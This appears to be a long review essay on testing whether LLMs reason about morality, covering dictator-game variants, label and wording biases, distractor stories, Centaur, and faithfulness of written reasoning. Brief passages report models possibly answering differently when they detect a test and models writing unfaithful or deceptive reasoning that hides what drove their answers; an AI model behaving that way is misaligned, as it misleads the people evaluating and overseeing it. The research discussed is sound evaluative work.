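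Human behaviour is a questionable standard in the kidney cases too. The participants were not medical experts, and a majority can be wrong about whether drinking should count against a patient. Hesitation is not always a virtue either. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), an article for Penn State, quotes Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, as suggesting that people may flip the coin because they "don't want to accept agency". Others may flip it because they think two patients with equal claims deserve equal chances. A developer who wants an LLM to hesitate in the right cases would have to decide which of these reasons is worth copying.

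## Changing the task to rule out recall and surface cues

An LLM can match people's choices in a dictator game without working anything out. Its training text includes descriptions of the game, reports of what people did in it and arguments about trolley problems. A model may give £5 out of £10 because its training text often describes half as the fair answer. It may respond to a cue in the wording, such as the word "share". It may also detect that a researcher is testing it and give the kind of answer its developers rewarded, even if it would divide a customer's money differently.

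Recall and surface cues can produce human-like averages. Researchers can distinguish them from reasoning by changing the task and checking whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

### Signs that a model already knows the game

A simple first check is to ask the model to recite the experiment. Gao, Burtch and colleagues did this in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024), using two games that measure how many steps ahead a player thinks. In the well-known beauty contest, everyone picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. In the less famous 11–20 game, two players each request and receive between 11 and 20 shekels. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. If you expect the other player to request 20, you should request 19 and collect 39. If you expect 19, you should request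 18, and so on.

In 100 attempts per model, the LLMs recited the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but they almost always failed to recite those of the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that LLMs think at least as many steps ahead as people in the beauty contest. In the 11–20 game, however, most of the advanced models thought fewer steps ahead. Gao and colleagues ran this game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024 and compared the results with those of 108 people. People typically asked for 17, which takes three steps of reasoning, while most of the advanced models asked for 19 or 20, which takes one step or none. No model's distribution of answers matched the human one.

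This is what one would expect if the models had succeeded in the famous game by memory, but there are other possible explanations. Some models got the rules of the 11–20 game wrong. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, treated asking for one shekel more as the way to earn the bonus. A model can also learn something from a text without being able to recite it. Today's models may do better, but Gao and colleagues warned that a later model might have memorised the game from their article. A test that works now may therefore need to be changed for later models.

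It is harder to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it can do so without mentioning it. Researchers could present the same decision as a laboratory game and as a small part of an ordinary job, such as dividing a leftover travel budget between two employees. Both versions must involve the same stakes and relationships, because otherwise a different answer may be a reasonable response to a different moral question.

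### One dictator game in four versions

A fuller procedure changes one thing at a time.

1. Rename the game and move it to a new setting, but keep the choice the same. A reasoner should decide as before. A system that has memorised an answer to "the dictator game" has lost its cue, so its answer may change.
2. Change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong. A reasoner should adjust. A system that relies on recall will still give the textbook answer.
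3. Change the order of the options and their labels. A reasoner should choose the same option wherever it appears. A system that favours the first option, or the letter B, will switch.
4. Add a detail that has no bearing on the decision. A reasoner should ignore it, while a system that responds to the mood of the text may shift.
5. Change one morally relevant fact and nothing else. A reasoner should move in the direction that the fact supports. A system that depends on other cues will not.

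Suppose an LLM gives away £5 of £10 and explains that the money is a windfall to which neither player has a better claim, so both should finish with the same amount. The table shows what should happen next if that explanation is true. One version combines the third and fourth steps.

| Version | Reasoner who holds that view | System that relies on cues |
|---|---|---|
| A courier divides ten meal vouchers with a colleague she will never meet | Gives 5 vouchers | May give any number |
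| The stranger already has £6 | Gives £2, so that both have £8 | Gives £5 |
| The list of gifts runs from £10 down to £0, after a story about a foul smell | Gives £5 | May change with the order or the story |
| The £10 is the stranger's wages, which the player received by mistake | Gives £10 | Gives £5 |

A program that always gives half would pass the voucher version and the reordered version, and fail the other two. A program that picks gifts at random would fail all four over repeated runs. Researchers therefore need all four versions. They also need to write down the predictions beforehand, because a different principle can justify different answers. For example, someone who thinks only the windfall matters, not what people already have, could reasonably give £5 to a stranger who has £6. Researchers also need to run each version many times, since an LLM's answers can vary even when the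 wording is identical.

Gao and colleagues' experiment shows why it helps to include both changes that should affect behaviour and changes that should not. In one variant of the 11–20 game, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11, and people choose 19 more often. In another variant, every request below 20 costs the player the same amount, and people play much as before. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers in either variant, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed theirs in both. If the researchers had used only the second variant, GPT-4 would have appeared to respond as people do.

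### Wording, order and labels

Results in the dictator game are sensitive to details that experimenters seldom report. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times with eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They then varied the amount, the unit (a currency or kilograms of rice) and the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything).

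Most models usually split the amount equally. But the long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models much more generous, including models from other companies. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though these are the same currency. It also became more generous with larger amounts, whereas people tend to become less generous. So two studies of the same model can report different levels of altruism because of text that neither mentions.

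Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's model hardly moved from an equal split in any of these conditions. That could reflect a stable commitment to fairness or a habit of dividing by two. The experiment could not separate these possibilities because none of its changes made an equal split wrong, as the version with the stranger's wages would.

Labels can even make a model appear to have a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study in which Takemoto asked LLMs whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They noticed that when the groups differed in size, Takemoto's program had made "Case 1" the option that spared the larger group about three-quarters of the time, so a model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2"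 to "(A)" and "(B)", LLaMA 2 nearly always chose B or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

They then balanced the scenarios and tried 16 formats with several models. The best of these, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in every format for only 12.6% of the scenarios. This sounds worse than it is. If a model stuck to its usual answer 88% of the time in each format, and the formats acted independently, it would be consistent across all 16 only 13% of the time:

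0.88¹⁶ ≈ 0.13

Swapping the two case labels changed 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, while trivial punctuation edits changed about 11%. Some of that 11% may be due to chance, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model give different answers to the same prompt.

### Saying no to both questions

Another way to check for consistency is to ask opposite questions. Someone who would help a roommate should answer yes to "Should I help?" and no to "Should I refuse to help?" *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared LLMs with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Further experiments used reworded dilemmas or ones taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

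404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that rewording the Reddit questions produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points between yes and no in people's answers. In the four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points because they tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

The models also showed a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. In dilemmas about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it required doing nothing. A study that used only dilemmas where doing nothing was the altruistic option would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

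These biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment that compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version that Meta had trained further to be a good chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the version without that training did not. Training that makes a model's answers more agreeable to users may therefore make its verdicts less consistent.

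Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas and collected more than 1.35 million answers. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be biased towards the word "no", towards the answer in a certain position, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these biases by reversing the questions and the order of the answer options, and then replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

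Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" regardless of the question. Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the same measure, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42, where 1 is the maximum). More reasoning reduced this to +0.22. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned longest, but every model showed at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero. Huang did not adjust for the large number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller biases may be due to chance.

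The same experiment gives some reason to think the models have stable underlying views. Huang also had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, and the ratings were fairly consistent across 24 forms of the question. When the models instead stated a decision in their own words and another model classified it, these decisions agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87). Forcing a model to answer yes or no therefore causes some of the inconsistency that researchers have attributed to its moral judgement.

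### Details that should not matter

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories before moral scenarios. A story might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, and the scenario then began "later". In the clearest scenarios, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action.

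Llama 3.2 3B is a very small model, and every kind of story, including the pleasant ones, made it less likely to do the right thing. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's fall came from adding a story at all. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the experiment, judged other people's conduct about the same with or without the stories.

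Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful. But the meta-analyses that May cites suggest that incidental disgust has at most a tiny effect on people's moral judgements. So a model that abandons an injured person after reading about a bad smell is not reproducing a well-established human weakness.

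*MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) tested a different skill, recognising the moral of a story. The researchers collected 709 fables and gave models five possible morals for each. In one fable, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward, and the wolf replies that she should be grateful to have kept her head. The correct moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. GPT-4o chose correctly 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85%.

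Since the models had probably read many of these fables, the researchers altered them. Replacing the animals with other plausible ones reduced GPT-4o's accuracy only to 82%, so it was not simply associating a wolf and a crane with a familiar lesson, though it could still have recognised the plot. They then added empty remarks such as "A fact is a fact" at the beginning and end, and put morals that matched those remarks among the options. This reduced accuracy to 76%, and all the changes together reduced it to 72%.

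When Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the correct moral with "None of the other options", GPT-4o chose that option only 30% of the time. They checked its wrong choices against an earlier test in which it had judged each moral true or false, and it had called about 21% of them false. They summarise this as the best models refuting their own answers in roughly 20% of cases, but that is a percentage of the wrong choices in this version, not of all answers. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about 15% of all fables (0.70 × 0.21). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong more often and contradicted itself in 38% of its wrong choices, or about 31% of all fables.

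These contradictions show that a model can choose the correct answer from a list without understanding well why the alternatives are wrong. They are weaker evidence about moral reasoning, because people may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above", and because finding a fable's lesson is closer to reading comprehension than to deciding what one ought to do.

### The dispute over Centaur

A model could also learn to imitate people directly. Binz and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Llama 3.1 on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well across 160 experiments, and also in experiments that its developers kept out of the training data, including some with new cover stories, altered structures or unfamiliar subjects. Centaur therefore appears to pass several of the tests that detect reliance on recall.

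Liu and Ding doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), they chose the four tasks on which it matched people best and changed its input in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the record of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J.

The last change has the clearest prediction. Suppose that people in the original experiment chose J 60% of the time, and that Centaur obeys the new order by giving J a probability of 99%. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person did, so a lower score is better. Centaur's average penalty would be

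−0.6 ln 0.99 − 0.4 ln 0.01 ≈ 1.85

Random guessing would score 0.69. If Centaur had understood the instruction, it should have become far worse than random guessing at predicting the original choices. Liu and Ding argue that it instead kept exploiting statistical patterns in the data. Ding told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that an overprepared student can similarly learn tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material. If new experiments contain the same patterns as the training data, success on them will not show whether a model is relying on such tricks.

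The other two changes are weaker evidence. A record of choices can be enough to predict the next one, since a player who has picked J eight times in a row may well pick it again. People do not always need instructions either. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* reports that people given irrelevant instructions ignored them and still did the underlying task well, as models do. But when the instructions were misleading, people followed them and models did not. This supports Liu and Ding's use of a misleading order, but undermines the assumption that a system with human-like understanding must fail without instructions.

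Independent tests of Centaur have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that its answers in the 11–20 game were varied but did not match people's. In the experiment Dolan describes, Centaur showed neither the omission bias nor the yes–no bias of the chatbot version of Llama. Like the Overcooked agents, Centaur learned to match people's choices, so even perfect predictions would support only the weakest of the five claims.

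### People are swayed by framing too

Someone defending the models could point out that people also give inconsistent answers. They judge the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem differently, and they give less in a dictator game when they also have the option of taking money. We don't conclude from this that people never reason about morality, so an LLM's inconsistency cannot, by itself, show that it does not reason.

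That is right, but inconsistencies differ in size and kind. In the Reddit dilemmas, the models' yes–no gap was two to seven times as large as people's. Oh and Demberg also cite work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which typing errors and jumbled letters significantly changed LLMs' survey answers, though they have little effect on people's. But some apparent framing effects are reasonable. Cronk's Maasai players learned from the word *osotua* what kind of relationship they were in, which can be a good reason to give a different amount.

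Where the inconsistencies occur also matters. If the reasons on each side of a dilemma are nearly equal, a slight influence can decide it, even for someone who weighs them carefully. Huang found this pattern in the newer models, where wording had the most effect when a model rated the two options similarly, and little or none when it clearly favoured one.

Oh and Demberg's results for Llama 3.1 70B look similar when the groups at risk differ in only one respect. They compared its answers to the same scenario in three formats, in which random guesses would disagree 75% of the time. The answers disagreed in 16% of cases when the choice was between people and pets, 22% when it was between more and fewer lives, and 70% when it was between men and women. Oh and Demberg treat the 70% figure as a failure, but an impartial reasoner has no reason to prefer men or women, so it is no surprise if the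 answer depends on the label. Llama 3.2 3B's readiness to ignore a hit-and-run victim is harder to excuse, because all the reasons favoured helping the victim.

Gao and colleagues recommend checking that a model's answers change in the same cases as people's. A model used as a stand-in for human participants should therefore show the same framing effects as people, but those effects count against a claim that it reasons well about morality. Such effects may also come from memory. Garcia and colleagues found that personal harm influenced the verdicts of two versions of GPT-3.5, but they used Greene's published scenarios, which may have been discussed in the models' training data along with the human verdicts.

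A larger response to relevant changes than to irrelevant ones would be evidence of reasoning. Suppose that learning that the £10 is the stranger's wages raises a model's average gift by £4, while rearranging the options changes it by 20p. The model is slightly inconsistent, but what the stranger is owed affects the gift far more than the order of the options does. If the figures were reversed, it would be hard to argue that the model was weighing reasons at all. The difference should also appear in new scenarios, persist when the labels change, and go in the direction that the relevant fact supports.

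Huang's experiment covers only part of this pattern for the 2026 models, because it varied the form of the questions but not the facts of the dilemmas. Huang notes, citing Haas and colleagues, that coherent answers do not establish moral competence. A model could give the same verdict on an act in every format because it has memorised that verdict, and only changing the facts would reveal this.

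## Testing whether the right considerations drive the answer

An LLM may give the same verdict however researchers phrase the question, but not for a moral reason. The fourth of the five claims is that morally relevant considerations drive an LLM's choices. If they do, the LLM would be morally competent and not just good at producing appropriate outputs. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, proposed ways to test this claim in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026).

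The difference between competence and mere performance matters most in cases nobody has tested. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale, for instance if hospitals use it to allocate organs. Joshua May, one of the team, has a theory of moral judgement that is relatively favourable to the idea of a reasoning machine. He told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that he doesn't think current AI systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. He objects to calling LLMs moral experts because doing so assumes they have a capacity that researchers cannot yet test for.

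### The father who donates sperm to his son

The first difficulty, the facsimile problem, is that nothing about how LLMs work guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. LLMs may also recall published dilemmas, so Haas and colleagues recommend new, adversarial questions, designed so that a system that only imitates moral reasoning will get them wrong.

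In one of their cases, a man donates sperm to his infertile son so that the son and his wife can have a child. Genetically, the child's grandfather is its father, and the man who raises it is its half-brother. The usual objections to incest do not apply, although the case sounds like incest. The donor and his daughter-in-law are not blood relatives, so there is no inbreeding, and nobody has sex with a relative. The case raises other questions, such as whether the wife agreed freely, what the family will tell the child, and what happens if the grandfather wants to act as a father.

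An LLM that condemns the donation because of inbreeding has responded to superficial features of the case. An LLM that avoids this mistake passes the adversarial test, but it may have been lucky or have encountered this example in training. Researchers therefore also need confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence that the relevant considerations affect its answer. They could make the wife the donor's niece, which would make inbreeding a real concern, or replace the father with an anonymous donor, which would remove the confusion of family roles but leave the question of what to tell the child. If the concerns the LLM raises change appropriately with each version, those facts are more likely to be driving its answer.

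The second difficulty is that morality has many dimensions, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party. The day of the week usually makes no difference. Haas and colleagues recommend substituting many such details into each question, some relevant and some not, to see whether a model can tell them apart. Researchers have to choose these details carefully because a normally irrelevant one can become relevant, as the day does if someone promised to tell the truth by Monday.

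The third difficulty is pluralism. Moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so a competent answer may differ from the researchers' answer key. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need to work together to develop tests for particular cultures. Until then, readers can at least ask who decided which considerations count as relevant in a test.

### What most evaluations leave out

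*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of LLMs. All but one test verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of a group of people. Only 33 have the model justify its verdict. Only 23 look at whether it can pick out the facts that matter, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral sensitivity, and only three test whether it notices that it needs more information.

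By their assessment, only one of the 69 datasets gives the model a raw stream of information and leaves it to find what is morally relevant. The others use scenarios whose writers have already picked out much of what matters. For example, a reader who learns that somebody "stole" a drug knows that theft is an issue, and can assume that any other detail is there for a reason. Nearly all the theories behind the datasets come from Western philosophy and psychology, which makes the problem of pluralism harder to notice.

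For the fourth claim, changing a scenario and watching how the verdict changes is more informative than asking a model for the relevant facts, because a model may list the right facts when asked and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on them. Snoswell and colleagues worry that some of the 23 papers on moral sensitivity measure it only indirectly, by changing scenarios in this way.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered story

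The three researchers also co-wrote *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment that tests moral sensitivity directly. The paper divides moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, combining those reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information would help.

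In their first experiment, six LLMs and 22 people without philosophical training did all five tasks for short scenarios, or vignettes, from a set of 12 that came from published research. The researchers then showed pairs of answers to 590 other people and asked which was better on each task. From these comparisons they estimated a score, β, for each LLM, with the human score fixed at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the LLM's answer to the human one is then

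1 / (1 + e^(−β))

At a β of 0.33, assessors would prefer the LLM about 58% of the time, and at a β of −0.35, about 41% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new vignettes based on unpublished stories, so the LLMs could not have seen them in training. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the stories to remove morally loaded words, and the finished vignettes hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. They recruited new human participants, added answers by professional philosophers, and had 586 people compare the results. The table lists the LLMs with a statistically significant difference from the non-expert humans.

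| Task | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Identify relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
| Weigh them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Give reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
| Reach a judgement | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
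| Recognise missing information | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash better than humans |

On the published vignettes, no LLM did significantly worse than people on any task. On the new vignettes, half of the LLMs did worse than people at finding what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from slightly better than people to clearly worse. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual vignettes make LLMs look more competent than they are.

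That is plausible, but the experiments changed several things at once. The new vignettes were both unfamiliar and cluttered, so we cannot tell whether the LLMs had relied on memory or had trouble with irrelevant details. The human answers came from different people, and if the second group wrote better ones, every LLM's β would fall. The assessors also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. A better experiment would present tidy and cluttered versions of the same new vignettes to the same assessors.

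The human standard was also higher than the phrase "non-expert humans" suggests, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers for each vignette but took each LLM's first answer. The LLMs that fell behind on the new vignettes might therefore have matched a typical human answer.

Professional philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers have no advantage in everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise better moral reasoning. On average, 73% of assessors agreed with the majority choice in the second experiment, which is not far above the 64% or so expected if eight people picked answers at random. Kilov and colleagues also acknowledge that the LLMs' writing style may have influenced the assessors.

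### The case that LLMs are better than this

Seth Lazar, who worked on both the survey and the experiments, has since argued that the pessimists overstate their findings. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed the MoReBench benchmark. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a test of how models reason, not only of the outcomes they choose. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each of its 1,000 dilemmas, listing the criteria a good analysis should meet, and an automated judge checks a model's analysis against that rubric. Even strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria.

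Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers tried to list everything that mattered, while the models wrote an ordinary analysis, which can be good without mentioning everything. So the researchers asked the models to write rubrics too. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the automated judge found 83.6% of the human rubrics' content in Gemini 2.5 Pro's rubrics, 88.0% in GPT-5.4's and 89.0% in Claude Opus 4.6's. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored between 68% and 72%.

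Zhu and Lazar then looked for considerations that appeared in only the human or only the model rubrics. A program compared the wording of the criteria numerically, and GPT-5.4 separately read both rubrics and listed what each had left out. They counted a criterion as unique only if both methods agreed. They used the 100 dilemmas in which the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the comparison favoured the philosophers. Even so, across 11 models they counted 5,748 criteria unique to the models' rubrics and 2,542 unique to the human ones.

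Much of that surplus concerns how to reason rather than what is at stake. Zhu and Lazar classify 2,559 of the models' unique criteria as practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or suggesting practical steps. Excluding this category on both sides lowers the ratio to about 1.6. The philosophers had slightly more unique criteria about consequences, harms and benefits (917 against 878), while the models had more about duties, rights and autonomy and more often mentioned deception and humiliation. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio, at 4.44, but it was also the judge, so it may have favoured rubrics like its own.

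Zhu and Lazar also asked why the models' ordinary analyses scored so poorly. MoReBench instructs its philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 classified many of the human criteria as too specific. The researchers replaced 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria with more general versions, and the models' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some increase was expected because more general criteria are easier to meet. Some of the original criteria required the model to mention a consideration and explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Rewriting such a criterion to require only a mention removes the part most relevant to whether the consideration influenced the answer.

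The reanalysis still weakens the case against LLMs. No human wrote an ordinary analysis for comparison, so a score of 70% does not show that the models fall short of people. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further, arguing that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites readers to test this by putting their own dilemmas to a capable model. That is a fair way to sample moral performance, but readers cannot tell from a good answer what produced it.

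### From a list of considerations to a decision

Suppose that an LLM has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. It writes that age, drinking and a history of cancer all matter, then picks the younger patient regardless of drinking or cancer history. Its list of considerations is correct, but only age affects its choice. Both DeepSeek models chose in much this way in the kidney experiments.

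Zhu and Lazar's results show that a model can list most of the considerations that matter and still be swayed by an irrelevant one. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model they tested, wrote rubrics that captured 81.2% of the human content, only a few points less than the best models. The same model became much less likely to help a hit-and-run victim after reading an unrelated story. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model may write good rubrics and fail in messier settings, and that their results do not settle whether its judgements rest on the right reasons.

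A model's list of considerations can be used to predict its verdicts. Kilov and colleagues had each LLM assign weights, adding up to 100, to the features it identified. Suppose a model is asked whether someone should tell a friend an unwelcome truth. It gives 30 points to a promise to be honest, 30 to the friend's need to know and 40 to the pain that the news will cause. The reasons for telling her total 60, against 40 for staying silent. If the researcher removes the promise from the story, the reasons for telling her fall to 30, and the model should advise silence. If it still advises telling her, either the promise did not have its stated weight or the model combined the considerations in some way other than adding their weights. Repeating this with each feature, over many scenarios, would show which of the stated considerations affect the verdict.

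### When the reasons and the choice come apart

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons LLMs gave with the actions they chose. It used more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Three other LLMs classified the responses using Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people appeal to punishment and self-interest in Stages 1 and 2, social expectations and rules in Stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles in Stages 5 and 6.

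The LLM judges put 86% of the responses in Stages 5 and 6. The researchers put about 20% of people in those stages and half at Stage 4. Reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models often gave a Stage 5 or 6 argument for a choice that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for large models trained to reason at length. Kasat and colleagues propose that LLMs have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

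Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, not the choices they make. Someone can argue from principle that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property, or that he should not because everyone's rights deserve respect. A model that gives a Stage 5 argument for an action that looks like Stage 4 may therefore be consistent, so this kind of mismatch is weak evidence that its stated reasons don't drive its choices. A clearer mismatch would be a model that argues for stealing the drug and then chooses not to steal it.

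Kasat and colleagues found that each model used language from much the same Kohlberg stage in every dilemma, which they treat as a failure to respond to the problem. But two Stage 5 arguments can depend on entirely different facts, so a model could stay at one stage and still be responding to each problem. Part of their human comparison came from the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare and did not measure Kohlberg's stages. The judges that assigned the stages were all LLMs, and although their averages were similar, they may have disagreed about individual responses.

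Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may be circular. Developers train models to give answers that raters find ethical, and such answers tend to use the language of rights and principles that defines the highest stages. This makes a high stage weak evidence of moral reasoning, but not evidence against it. LLMs do not develop through the stages as children do, which bears on the fifth claim, that the process is like the human one. But an LLM could respond to the right considerations without having passed through Stage 2.

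The researchers suggest that a better test would use dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding argument supports the wrong action. A model should then choose the right action only if it follows the considerations rather than the language.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what produced the answer

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not reliably show what drives the answer. Researchers can test its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what produced the answer, by adding something to a question that pushes a model towards a particular answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Kasat and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues from 2023 in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had influenced them. They also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and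 DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, review further evidence on models' written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that this reasoning became less faithful as models became more capable. Chua and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to misbehave in narrow ways sometimes wrote down their deceptive plans and sometimes gave innocent-sounding reasons for the same kind of conduct. Outside researchers often can't see the reasoning, because companies increasingly encrypt it. Some companies publish a summary instead, but the summary may be unfaithful to the reasoning.

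Reasoning that an LLM writes before its verdict can still influence the verdict, because the model produces text one piece at a time and each piece depends on the text before it. A researcher can test this by editing the reasoning, for example by changing a statement that the stranger needs the money to one that the stranger is rich. The model should then give less. If it gives the same amount, it probably did not rely on that statement. An explanation that a model writes after its verdict cannot have produced the verdict, but it may still correctly describe what did.

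### Asking a model to defend its verdict

In September 2026, Henselmans and colleagues proposed judging LLMs by how well they defend whatever verdict they reach. The method uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's work on argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of argument. Each scheme comes with critical questions that anyone who uses it should be able to answer. For example, an LLM may advise telling a friend about her husband's affair because honesty is important and telling her would be honest. The critical questions for this pattern include whether other values conflict with honesty and whether there is a better way to act on it.

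The procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads a dilemma, reasons about it, gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argument scheme and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma. It does this separately for the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers. They judge whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant to the conclusion and whether they give sufficient grounds for it.

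The researchers tested nine models on 200 dilemmas in which neither option was clearly better. The models almost always gave relevant answers. A judge found at least one outright failure, usually insufficient grounds, in 18.2% of the scored defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two-thirds of these. The low-scoring defences were about as long as the high-scoring ones but contained more words such as "might" and "could". The models rarely contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright (2.1%).

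The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. But failures were uncommon, and two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. Both judges were among the nine models they assessed, and GPT-5.4 performed best.

Henselmans and colleagues conclude that these results count against the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis, which holds that an imitation of moral reasoning fails when someone questions its individual steps. The results do show that models can respond to objections. But LLMs are trained on many objections and replies, so a model that can imitate a first argument may also be able to imitate a reply to an objection. Similarly, a skilled lawyer can defend either side of a case, so the quality of the defence does not reveal which considerations led the client to act.

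A low score can be misleading too. In a dilemma without a clear answer, a model that says "you may be right about that" could be responding to a good reason. The researchers recognise this problem. Their scoring records that the model has narrowed its claim, but does not measure whether it was right to do so.

For every model that the researchers could compare, they identified different main argument schemes in the reasoning before the verdict and the justification after it in at least 20% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the classifications before the verdict and 16% after it. A reader who sees only the justification may therefore overestimate how much the earlier reasoning relied on consequences. Some of the difference may arise because the judge had to choose one label for a text that could contain several arguments.

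The models also defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most 0.037 on any criterion, each scored from 0 to 1. This may be because the researchers gave them the reasoning again before questioning them about it, so they had more material to use.

### Testing coherence without a human baseline

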